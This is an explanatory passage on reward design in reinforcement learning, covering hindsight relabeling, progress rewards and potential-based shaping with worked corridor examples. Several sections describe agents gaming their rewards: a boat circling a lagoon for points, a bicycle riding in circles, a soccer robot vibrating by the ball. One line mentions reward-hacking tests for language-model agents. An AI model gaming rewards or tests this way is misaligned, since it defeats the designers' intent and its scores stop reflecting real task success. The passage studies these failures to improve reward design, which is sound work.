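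### Learning from failed attempts

High initial estimates are easy to set in a table, where each action has its own entry. A neural network spreads each update over similar states, so its estimates may no longer show clearly what the agent has tried. *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how, as a result, an agent that gets −1 on every step of a failed run learns nothing from it. Designers can add a shaping reward or reuse the failed run as a success at reaching a different goal.

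Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced the second approach in 2017 as Hindsight Experience Replay. It requires a policy that takes both the state and the goal as inputs. Suppose the robot is told to reach cell 10 but is in cell 4 when its time runs out. The algorithm stores the run twice, once with the original goal and once with cell 4 as the goal, and recalculates the rewards for the second copy. In that copy, the step that reaches cell 4 earns the arrival reward, so the robot can learn how to get there, and the network may generalize to cells farther on. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) describes the effect as an implicit curriculum, because the substitute goals are easy at first and move closer to the real ones as the agent improves.

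The algorithm must choose a state as the substitute goal. *ACDER* (2020) reports that the best choice in the original experiments was a random state from later in the same run, with four or eight substitute goals for each original. With four, 80% of the training data has a substitute goal.

*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists the method's assumptions. The reward for each goal must be a yes/no test, a function must identify the goal achieved in any state, and the algorithm must be able to calculate the reward for a substitute goal. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that the chance of reaching the real goal by random exploration falls exponentially with its distance, so the agent may only ever learn from failures.

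A simpler variant of the method uses no reward and trains the agent to imitate its own runs as if it had been pursuing the substitute goals. This ignores the agent's failure to reach the original goal. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) also uses those failures to teach the agent which actions were unsuitable for the original goal.

Other recent work extends relabeling to goals stated in ordinary language. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to robot controllers that take camera images and written instructions. When a robot fails at a task, the method identifies a task that the attempt did accomplish and trains on that, so that the skill carries over to the original task. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) uses a vision-language model to write a new instruction that matches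 the agent's whole route instead of just its endpoint.

*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) uses relabeling to train language models on arithmetic. It pairs a derivation that gives a wrong answer with a modified problem for which that answer is right, and reports faster learning and higher final accuracy. Relabeling is harder to justify here than for a robot, because a derivation with a mistake in the middle may not be a valid solution to any problem, whereas a robot in cell 4 has certainly reached cell 4. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) instead changes a language model's prompt beforehand to make success more likely, then corrects the update so that training still serves the original task.

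### Traps and risky shortcuts

Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, study environments with traps, such as staircases for indoor robots and steep slopes for outdoor ones. In these environments, reaching the goal at all is often more important than reaching it quickly. They show that if any plan can reach the goal, the plan with the highest expected return is guaranteed to reach it under undiscounted step penalties, but not under discounted step penalties or discounted arrival rewards.

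Suppose a robot can take a shortcut past a staircase or a safe route that is ten steps longer. If it falls, it is stuck for good. With an arrival reward and γ = 0.9, the safe route earns $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of the return of a successful shortcut, so the shortcut has the higher expected return even if the robot has a 60% chance of falling. With γ = 0.99, the shortcut is still better at a 9% chance. Discounted penalties of −1 per step lead to the same choices, because at γ = 0.9 an infinite series of them adds up to only −10. Without discounting, the penalties for being stuck forever add up without limit, so the safe route is better if the shortcut carries any chance of falling.

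That guarantee depends on the penalties continuing forever. If the designer ends every episode after 100 steps, a fall leads to a total penalty of at most 100. A 5-step shortcut with a 10% chance of falling then has an expected penalty of 14.5, which is lower than the safe route's 15.

Discounting also favors gambles when there are no traps. With γ = 0.9, a route that always takes three steps has an arrival return of 0.81. A route that takes one or five steps with equal probability has the same average length but an expected return of 0.83. Koenig shows that maximizing a discounted arrival reward is equivalent to being risk-seeking about the number of steps. In his example of stacking and painting blocks, the safest plan always takes 6 minutes, while a second plan averages 21 minutes but can finish in 3. The second plan is best only if the discount factor per minute is below about 0.01, so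 the preference for risk is mild at ordinary discount factors.

Koenig and Liu's remedy is to delete the states from which the agent can't reach the goal, along with the actions that might lead to them. The best plan then always reaches the goal, even with discounting. But the designer or planner has to know where these traps are, and an agent learning by trial and error doesn't know that at the start.

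### What the reward leaves open

Both versions specify where the agent should end up and leave it to work out how to get there. This can be a strength. For example, *Improving Reinforcement Learning Speed for Robot Control*, a companion paper by Matignon and colleagues, describes a test task in which the agent must swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The pendulum has to swing back and forth several times to build momentum, so it must repeatedly move away from its target. A reward for being near the top doesn't penalize those detours, and a designer could write it without having thought of swinging.

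A reward for reaching a target state also doesn't penalize side effects the designer forgot to mention. Two routes of equal length have the same return, even if the robot knocks over a vase on one of them. If the route that breaks the vase is one step shorter, it has the higher return. Similarly, a reward based only on an object's final position doesn't specify how the robot should handle the object.

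Step penalties offer a partial solution, because they can differ between actions. If the penalty is 20 for crossing a wet floor and 1 for every other step, the robot will go around the floor whenever the detour adds fewer than 19 steps. But the designer has to anticipate the wet floor and decide how many extra steps the robot should take to avoid it.

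## Rewarding progress toward a target

The corridor robot takes 100 random steps on average to reach its charger, and a reward for arriving gives it nothing to learn from until then. If the designer rewards progress instead, the robot can learn the right move in each cell from the next reward alone, so it would go straight to the charger even with a discount factor of 0.

Mataric (1996), in *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems*, argued for progress rewards on physical robots, which can't run nearly as many trials as a simulator. Four wheeled robots had to learn when to search for pucks, carry them home, avoid each other and rest. They received rewards from "progress estimators", functions that return a positive or negative reward according to measurable progress toward a particular goal. Mataric expected these to speed up learning, make the learner less sensitive to occasional errors, discourage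 it from switching back and forth between behaviors, and make it less likely to be rewarded for an unsuitable behavior that reached the goal by luck.

### One-sided progress, signed progress and velocity

Let d(s) be the distance from state s to the target. A one-sided progress reward pays for approach and ignores retreat:

$$R(s, a, s') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d(s') < d(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

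A signed progress reward also penalizes moving away from the target. In the corridor, the progress formula d(s) − d(s′) gives −1 for a step away from the charger.

For a moving robot, the designer can instead reward the component of its velocity that points toward the target. Over a short time step, the distance to the target falls by about this component times the length of the step, so the reward is signed progress in different units. Replacing negative values with 0 makes the reward one-sided. If the designer rewards speed in any direction, the robot gets as much reward for circling the target as for approaching it at the same speed.

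*Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial for the robot simulator Isaac Sim, uses a velocity reward that multiplies a small wheeled robot's forward speed by a measure of how well it faces a commanded direction. The robots learned quickly, but they drove in reverse when the command pointed behind them, because both factors were then negative and their product was positive. The product correctly measures motion in the commanded direction, but it doesn't depend on which end of the robot goes first.

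### Repeatable credit

Suppose the reward in the corridor is one-sided progress plus a bonus B for arriving. Episodes end on arrival or after 100 steps, and there is no discounting. Going straight to the charger earns 10 + B. But the robot can also step back and forth and arrive on step 100, after 55 steps toward the charger and 45 away from it. Each step toward the charger earns 1, so this route earns 55 + B. Both routes collect the bonus, so no value of B makes the direct route better.

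With discounting, the bonus can help, because it is worth less to a robot that arrives later. The table shows the returns when there is no step limit.

| Behavior | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the charger | 6.5 + 0.39B | 9.6 + 0.91B |
| Step between cells 0 and 1 forever | 5.3 | 50.3 |
| Go to cell 9, then step between cells 8 and 9 forever | 8.0 | 54.1 |

At γ = 0.9, going straight to the charger earns a higher return than looping at the start, even without a bonus. Looping next to the charger earns more than either, because the robot collects nine rewards on the way there. Preventing this takes a bonus of more than about 3.7. At γ = 0.99, the bonus must exceed 44.5 to make going straight better than looping at the start, and 48.7 to make it better than looping next to the charger.

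These thresholds come from the robot's choice in cell 9, where arriving earns 1 + B and looping forever earns γ/(1 − γ²). Without a bonus, arriving is better only if γ is below about 0.62. As γ approaches 1, the bonus needed to make arriving better grows without limit. Designers often choose a discount factor close to 1 so that the agent will plan ahead, but this makes a one-sided progress reward more dangerous.

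The designer can also penalize every step. Without discounting, a step away and a step back earn 1 in total, so the loop loses reward only if the penalty is above 0.5 per step. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example with a penalty of 1 per step, an extra 3 for each step in the right direction, and 100 for reaching the goal. Going back and forth once earns 3 − 2 = 1, so an agent that repeats this for long enough can earn more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

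Anas, Ong and Malik (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Mapless Crowd Navigation*, used a step penalty to stop a robot from oscillating around its goal to collect progress rewards. The robot got 1 whenever its distance to the goal fell and another 1 whenever it turned closer to the goal's direction, with no matching penalty for moving or turning away. The researchers subtracted 2 at every step, which cancels the most that a single step can earn from progress, so the robot can only earn a positive total by reaching the goal or one of the waypoints, each worth 200. It reached the goal in every test, in four kinds of simulated crowd. The researchers didn't train a robot without the step penalty, so their results don't show how much it helped.

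### Charging for retreat

Signed progress removes the profit from looping. Without discounting, the rewards along a route of T steps add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(d(s_t) - d(s_{t+1})\big) = d(s_0) - d(s_T)$$

Every distance except the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so these distances cancel. In the corridor, the sum is the starting distance minus the final distance, 10 − 0 = 10, for every route that reaches the charger, whether it takes 10 steps or 100. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) states the general rule for undiscounted tasks that shaping rewards should add up to zero around any cycle of states. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved which shaping rewards are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

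With undiscounted signed progress, every route that reaches the target earns the same total reward of 10, so the robot gains nothing by arriving sooner. Designers usually add a discount or a step penalty. *RL STaR Platform* (2020) describes a simulated rover that earns a positive reward for moving closer to its waypoint and a negative one for moving away. A constant penalty at each step discourages slow movement, and another penalty discourages unnecessary turning.

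Rewards for overtaking in racing need the same symmetry. If a car earned a reward for passing an opponent and lost nothing when the opponent passed it, it could earn the reward repeatedly by dropping back and overtaking again. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) lists a penalty for losing position among the reward terms of GT Sophy, an agent that plays a racing game. The term counts only opponents within a certain distance, so gains and losses are sure to cancel only while the opponent stays in range.

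### The bicycle, the soccer player and the boat

Three old cases of agents collecting the same reward repeatedly still appear in lectures and papers on reward design. The earliest comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, quoted in Klassen's slides, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal and didn't punish it for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

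If the goal is far away, half of each circle brings the bicycle closer. With a radius of 20 meters, the agent is rewarded for approaching by 40 meters each lap and is not penalized for then retreating by 40 meters. A signed reward would have penalized the retreat, canceling the reward for the approach. Randløv and Alstrøm went on to solve the full task, and later agents have managed much harder riding. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) reports agents that steer a simulated bicycle through full circles, slaloms and lane changes at 2 to 7 meters per second.

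In the soccer case, the reward was for an event instead of a distance. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), citing Ng and colleagues, describes a robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. Touching the ball is a step toward scoring, but the robot could repeat it indefinitely.

*Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills* (2016) measured similar behavior in simulated soccer. A striker received small rewards for moving to the ball and for dribbling from far away. It learned to dribble for a while and then stand on the ball, and it scored 1.7 goals on average. A second agent had to keep its average reward above a threshold. It couldn't do this with the small rewards alone, so it learned to shoot, scoring 74 goals. The second agent also earned more reward, so the first striker, unlike the looping robot in the corridor, had not found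 the best policy under its reward function.

Designers can keep such credit but limit its total. Andre and Teller (1999) did this in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, where they evolved a simulated soccer team by selecting and recombining programs. They gave credit for getting near the ball, kicking it, scoring goals and winning, and scaled the credits so that each item counted more than all the lesser ones combined. The small credits helped early teams that couldn't yet score, and had almost no effect once a team could. The team finished in the middle of the rankings at the 1998 RoboCup, a robot soccer competition.

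*Google Research Football* (2019), a simulated soccer environment, divides the opponent's half into 10 regions and gives a reward of 0.1 the first time the team has the ball in each region during an episode. A team that scores from a distance also gets the rewards for the regions it skipped, so shooting early doesn't reduce its total. The rewards for advancing up the field add up to at most 1 per episode, the same as the reward for a goal. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses these checkpoint rewards. However, they depend on the past, so the agent has to be able to observe which regions it has already been rewarded for.

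The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would think the aim is to finish the race quickly, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect success in the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% higher than human players.

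*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. This description makes sense if the true reward is for finishing the race, but OpenAI trained the agent on the game's own score, which doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The targets were a proxy for the whole task, and they measured progress only as long as the boat hit each one once.

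A simplified version called Boat Race makes the arithmetic easy to check. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses it, and *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) shows the board. The track is a ring of eight cells, four of which have an arrow pointing clockwise. The agent receives a reward of −1 for every step and another 3 for entering an arrow cell in the arrow's direction.

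A full lap takes 8 steps and earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4. Stepping onto an arrow cell and back off takes 2 steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1, so 8 steps of this also earn 4. From the starting corner, both behaviors produce the same sequence of rewards (2, −1, 2, −1 and so on), so no discount factor can make the agent prefer the lap. *Traversing the solution space* reports that an agent trained on this reward learns to step back and forth by itself. A hidden score goes up for each clockwise move and down for each counterclockwise one, so stepping back and forth scores 0. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes Boat Race among its tests of language-model agents.

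### When the route first leads away

Penalizing moves away from the target causes trouble when the agent must move away to reach it. Suppose a wall stands between the robot and a charger 3 cells away. The only route takes the robot 5 steps away, to a distance of 8, and then 8 steps toward the charger.

Without discounting, signed progress gives this route a return of −5 + 8 = 3, so the later rewards more than offset the penalties for the detour. With γ = 0.9, the return falls to −0.73 because the penalties come first and are discounted less. The robot then does better by staying at the wall for a return of 0, unless an arrival bonus above 2.6 makes the detour worthwhile. At γ = 0.99, the route has a return of 2.4 even without a bonus.

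Even where the detour has the highest return, the agent may never find it. In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) trained agents in mazes with a reward of 1 if an episode ended at the goal and a penalty equal to the final distance from the goal if it didn't. Among unsuccessful runs from the same starting point, this reward ranks outcomes in the same order as undiscounted signed progress. Reaching the goal gave the highest reward, but the agents never reached it. In one maze, they consistently entered a corridor at the top and stayed there, because small changes to their behavior only took them farther from the goal.

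Their solution was to run the agent twice from the same start toward the same goal. Each attempt is rewarded for ending close to the goal and far from where the other ended. If the closer attempt fails to reach the goal, the algorithm usually leaves it out of the update, so the agent doesn't learn to return to the same dead end. With this method, agents found the goal in all five training runs. Hindsight relabeling, which uses no distance reward, succeeded in only one of five training runs in the simpler maze.

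In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) found the same problem in simulated drone racing. They compared signed progress toward the next gate with a sparser reward for passing gates and completing laps. On two of their courses, obstacles forced a drone to fly away from the next gate before reaching it. The table gives the share of 50 three-lap trials that each drone completed.

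| Track | Signed progress | Gates and laps only |
|---|---|---|
| Figure-eight, open | 100% | 100% |
| Figure-eight, with obstacles | 0% | 98% |
| Complex, open | 98% | 94% |
| Complex, with obstacles | 0% | 0% |

On the open tracks, drones trained without the progress reward took 11 to 13% longer per lap than drones trained with it. On the tracks with obstacles, drones trained with the progress reward couldn't complete a single lap. Removing it solved the problem on one track but not on the other, where the drone still had to discover a difficult route. Pasumarti and colleagues got better results by training two drones to race each other for the gate and lap rewards, which led the drones to try a wider range of behaviors.

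Often the problem is that the reward measures distance in a straight line. *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (2021) recommends counting the actions the agent still needs to reach the goal. By that measure, the robot behind the wall starts 13 steps from its charger, and every step of the detour counts as progress. In driving and racing, distance along the road is a similar measure. MetaDrive, a driving simulator, rewards movement along the lane toward the destination. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) measures progress along the center line of the track. This reward also needs a penalty for leaving the track, because a car that cuts a corner still advances along the center line.

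The designer has to know the route to measure progress along it. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives an example from Kangaroo, an Atari game in which the player climbs through a series of platforms. The agent is rewarded for moving left on some platforms and right on others, with a further reward for moving up, so the designer has effectively written down the path. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) measures progress in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, by searching for the remaining distance to a solution, so a designer who can run the search can already solve the puzzle.

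A designer who doesn't know the route can at least stop penalizing detours. *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018), a benchmark based on the Sonic video games, rewards moving right and penalizes moving left, but it removes the penalty for its own baseline agents. To keep an agent from collecting reward by moving back and forth, a designer can reward only progress past the farthest point reached so far. If the corridor robot goes from cell 7 back to cell 3, it loses no reward, but it gets no more until it reaches cell 8. As *Gotta Learn Fast* points out, removing the penalty still gives the agent no information about when or how to go back.

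## Progress rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

With discounting, signed progress can discourage a necessary detour, as it did for the robot behind the wall. Ng, Harada and Russell removed this effect in 1999 by putting the discount factor into the shaping reward. Their method starts from a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, usually a higher one for states closer to the goal. At each step, the designer adds this shaping reward to the true reward:

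$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Their theorem states that the extra reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any Φ. If Φ is minus the distance to the target and there is no discounting, F is the signed progress reward d(s) − d(s′).

### The proof and the telescoping sum

The slides by Klassen go through the proof. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected true return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The Bellman equation splits this return into the next reward and the discounted value of the best action after that, averaged over the possible next states:

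$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and both add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets. Since Φ(s′) doesn't depend on the next action, it can move inside the maximum:

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} \big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

The first three terms in the brackets are the shaped reward R + F, so Q* − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task. When the discount factor is below 1 and Φ is bounded, that equation has only one bounded solution, so Q* − Φ gives the optimal values of the shaped task. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change.

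The same relation holds for the values of any fixed policy. A policy whose return is 0.1 below the best without shaping is also 0.1 below the best with shaping, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

The sum of the shaping rewards gives another view of the result. Over T steps,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent gains each intermediate state's potential on entering it and loses that potential on leaving, with the same discount both times, so the two cancel. If the episode ends in a state with zero potential, or continues forever, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent starts and not on what it does.

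### The corridor with a potential

For the corridor robot, let Φ(s) = −d(s), which is −10 in cell 0 and 0 at the charger, and let γ = 0.9. Pushing against the wall in cell 0 earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. The first step to the right earns 0.9 × (−9) + 10 = 1.9. The table compares four behaviors when the true reward is 1 on arrival.

| Behavior from cell 0 | Shaping rewards | Shaping return | Total return |
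|---|---|---|---|
| Push against the wall forever | 1, 1, 1, ... | 10 | 10 |
| Step between cells 0 and 1 forever | 1.9, 0, 1.9, 0, ... | 10 | 10 |
| Push once, then go straight | 1, 1.9, 1.8, ..., 1.0 | 10 | 10.35 |
| Go straight to the charger | 1.9, 1.8, ..., 1.0 | 10 | 10.39 |

The shaping return is 10 in every row, so only the true reward makes going straight the best choice. But the robot can still learn which way to go from the shaping reward at each step. In cell 0, a step right earns 0.9 more than pushing the wall, and in every other cell it earns 1.8 more than a step left.

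The robot behind the wall, 3 cells from its charger, now earns more by making the detour than by staying put. Staying put earns 0.3 per step, for a discounted return of 3. The 13-step detour earns the same 3 from shaping, plus 0.28 from the arrival reward.

Shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so it doesn't widen the action gap, which Sowerby and colleagues found important for fast learning. In cell 0, a wasted step lowers the robot's return by 0.04 with or without shaping. If shaping helps, it does so early in training, when the agent's value estimates are still far from the true values.

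### Why other additions are less safe

Conversely, Ng and colleagues also proved that any addition other than a discounted difference of potentials can lead to a suboptimal policy unless the designer assumes something about the task. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* state more precisely that for every such addition, there are some transition probabilities and some true reward for which no policy that is optimal with the addition is optimal without it.

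Suppose two routes lead from the same state to the end of an episode, and the addition gives 2 more in total on route A than on route B. If the total true reward is 1 higher on route B, then B is better without the addition and A is better with it. To prevent such reversals, the addition must have the same total on every route from a given state to the end. It then has a potential, which at each state is minus the total from that state to the end.

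The converse covers all possible environments, so an addition without a potential may still be harmless in a particular one. One-sided progress, for example, is harmless in the corridor if the arrival reward is large enough. On a track where the robot can wait or advance but never reverse, it is harmless with any positive arrival reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterizes all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies. A designer has to know how the environment works to safely use an addition without a potential, but doesn't need that knowledge to use one with a potential.

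### What happens when an episode ends

The telescoping sum leaves the term γᵀΦ(s_T), so the potential must be zero in every state that ends an episode. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) credits this condition to a 2017 paper by Grześ.

Suppose the charger is 50 cells away, the designer sets Φ to the cell number, and a fall down a stairwell beside cell 9 ends the episode. If Φ isn't set to zero in the states that end the episode, a robot that falls on step 10 gets a total discounted shaping reward of 0.9¹⁰ × 9, or about 3.1. A robot that reaches the charger on step 50 gets only 0.9⁵⁰ × 50, or about 0.26, plus less than 0.01 for arriving, so the best policy is to fall down the stairs.

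Researchers set the potential differently when a time limit cuts an episode short. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, require it to be zero, while Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, keep the ordinary potential. The potential must be zero if the learning algorithm counts the return after the cutoff as zero, but should stay if the algorithm estimates the return the agent would have earned, because the task has not ended in that case.

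If the final potential is set to zero and the other potentials are negative, entering any ending state gives a positive reward of −Φ(s). With Φ = −d in the original corridor, falling down a stairwell beside cell 5 gives 5 at once, while a step toward the charger gives 1.4. The fall has no overall advantage, because walking on to the charger would give the same discounted total of 5. But early in training, the robot's estimates don't yet include those later rewards, so the fall can look better.

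Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured this effect on a small grid divided by a line of lava with one gap. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no true reward. During the first 500,000 training steps, agents without shaping ended 23% of their episodes in lava, compared with 53% for agents shaped with a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal. The theorem guarantees only that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so it doesn't rule out more failures during training.

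### Shaping as a choice of initial estimates

In Q-learning, adding a potential has the same effect as changing the initial estimates. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares an agent that receives shaping rewards with one that receives only the true reward but starts with Φ(s) added to each of its estimates. If both have the same experiences, they make identical updates. The shaped agent corrects its estimate in proportion to

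$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

The other agent's estimates for s′ and s are higher by Φ(s′) and Φ(s), so the same two potentials appear in its correction. Both agents therefore make the same correction, and their estimates remain exactly Φ apart.

The agents also behave the same way if they choose actions based only on the differences between estimates. Such rules include always taking the action with the highest estimate, usually taking it but sometimes moving at random, and the common softmax rule, which gives actions with higher estimates a higher probability. Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa and related algorithms, and recommends that designers who keep estimates in a table simply enter the potentials as starting values.

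Because of this equivalence, shaping can reproduce the problem with pessimistic estimates that Koenig and Simmons, as well as Matignon and colleagues, described. If the corridor robot's estimates start at 0, then Φ = −d has the same effect as starting them at −10 in cell 0 and −1 in cell 9. These values are pessimistic because they are below 0, the threshold for an arrival reward. If the robot pushes the wall first, it receives a reward of 1, its estimate for pushing rises, and it keeps pushing until a random move takes it to the right.

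The potential Φ(s) = s/10 ranks the cells in the same order but avoids this problem. It is set to 0 at the charger because the episode ends there. Pushing the wall now earns nothing, steps left earn a negative reward, and steps right from cells 0 to 8 earn between 0.01 and 0.09. The last step earns the arrival reward of 1 minus cell 9's potential of 0.9, for a total of 0.1.

Müller and Kudenko derive general conditions of this kind and propose adding a constant to Φ everywhere except in ending states. They tested different constants on a 25 × 25 grid with an arrival reward and initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1. Only agents whose constant matched their initial estimates learned the best policy within 250,000 steps. When a penalty of 1 per step replaced the arrival reward, even the matching constant failed in some runs. The constant made every ending very rewarding, including running out of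 time, and the agents in those runs learned to return to wherever the time limit had stopped them before.

In the 50-cell corridor with Φ(s) = s/50 and γ = 0.9, a step right from cell 10 or beyond earns a negative shaping reward, because the discount removes more than the step adds. Adding a constant to Φ can't give the shaping reward the correct sign for every step, left and right. Müller and Kudenko instead use potentials that grow exponentially. If each step toward the goal multiplies Φ by more than 1/γ, or about 1.11 here, every such step except the last earns a positive shaping reward.

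### Good and bad potentials

The ideal potential is the optimal value function V*, the best expected return from each state. The best action then has an average shaped reward of 0 and every other action has less, so the agent can recognize the best action without looking ahead. A designer who knew V* would already have solved the task, but an estimate can help. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues estimated V* for a grid where 80% of moves went as intended. They divided the remaining distance in cells by 0.8 and used the negative of the result as the potential. For a task with flags to collect in order, their potential also depended on how many flags the agent already had.

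*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount. Khabibullaev and Dandekar registered their main comparisons in advance, then tested how much the choice of potential matters in 160 training runs. They used the lava grid and another grid with a wall in place of the lava. The agent saw only a square of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells around itself. The table gives the average success rate over all of training, with ten runs for each entry.

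| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | One-sided progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | not tested |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | not tested |

None of the 20 agents trained with the one-sided progress reward learned either task, and nearly all their test episodes contained loops. Most agents trained with the straight-line potential, which used the same distances, did learn.

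The shortest-path potential helped on the lava grid, where agents without shaping mostly failed because they couldn't find the gap. With the larger view, there was little room for improvement on the wall grid. With the smaller view, three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential never learned to get past the wall, while every agent without shaping did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the reward for standing still was the cause, since it is largest far from the goal when potentials are negative. They added 1 to the potential to turn that reward into a penalty, but two of ten agents still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

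To avoid designing a potential by hand, *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's current estimate of V*, multiplied by a constant, as the potential. Across 40 Atari games, this improved the median score, but the comparison used the best of six constants for each game, which favors the method. A constant of about 2 gave the best overall results, though the proof that learning converges covers only much smaller positive constants, below about 0.005 at γ = 0.99.

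A potential that changes during training still preserves the best policy, provided the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same one added when it arrived. But *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) says that the relationship between the speed of such changes and the stability of learning is unresolved.

### Advice that has no potential form

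Some useful advice is about actions instead of states. For example, in pole balancing, a designer may want to reward pushing the cart in the direction the pole is leaning. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that people may find it difficult or impossible to write their advice as a potential.

Harutyunyan and colleagues designed a method to convert any advice into a potential that the agent learns during training. Behboudian and colleagues later found an error in its proof. The method corrected for the potential's initial value, but it needed to correct for the current one. Even on a four-cell grid, agents given bad advice failed to learn the best policy. Fixing the error restored the guarantee, but good advice then slowed learning.

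Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping, does not change the reward. The agent learns one set of estimates from the true reward and another from the advice. It multiplies the advice estimate for each action by a weight that falls from 1 to 0 during training, adds the estimate from the true reward, and chooses the action with the highest total. Once the weight is 0, the advice no longer affects the agent's choices, so the agent can still learn the best policy. In a 20 × 20 grid and in pole balancing, agents with good advice learned faster than agents without any. On the four-cell grid, agents also recovered from bad advice. However, Behboudian and colleagues tuned the speed of the decay separately for good and bad advice, and a designer may not know whether their advice is good.

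Removing the advice can also hurt an agent that still needs it. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested explicit shaping on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, where agents usually need a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Performance fell sharply halfway through training, as the weight on the bonus approached 0, and never recovered.

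Forbes and colleagues also tested a method that puts the bonus in potential-based form by subtracting the whole bonus at the end of the episode. Because of discounting, the final penalty needed to cancel the bonus grows with the length of the episode. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first of 1,000 steps requires a final penalty of about 23,000. Agents trained this way never scored. A version that subtracted each bonus one step later did better, but still not as well as the ordinary bonus.

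Their own method adjusts the bonus only when the bonus would change which actions look better than the agent's current policy. This can preserve the best policy without a potential, but the method relies on the agent's estimates of future rewards, which are poor early in training. A version that phased in the adjustments scored higher than the ordinary bonus.

### The same terms as states and as changes

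Much of this evidence comes from grids and games, but Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) tested potentials on a simulated MIT Humanoid robot in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. The robot had to run and turn at commanded speeds using ten leg joints. A basic reward function rewarded matching those speeds and penalized problems such as high torques and falls. The researchers added three shaping terms, for an upright body, a height of 0.6 meters, and straight, symmetrical legs, each a bell-shaped function of the error.

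One group of robots received the three terms as target-state rewards, calculated at every step from the robot's current posture. A second group received the change in each term from one step to the next, and a third received only the basic reward. Jeon and colleagues trained each group ten times and compared the groups by the basic reward alone.

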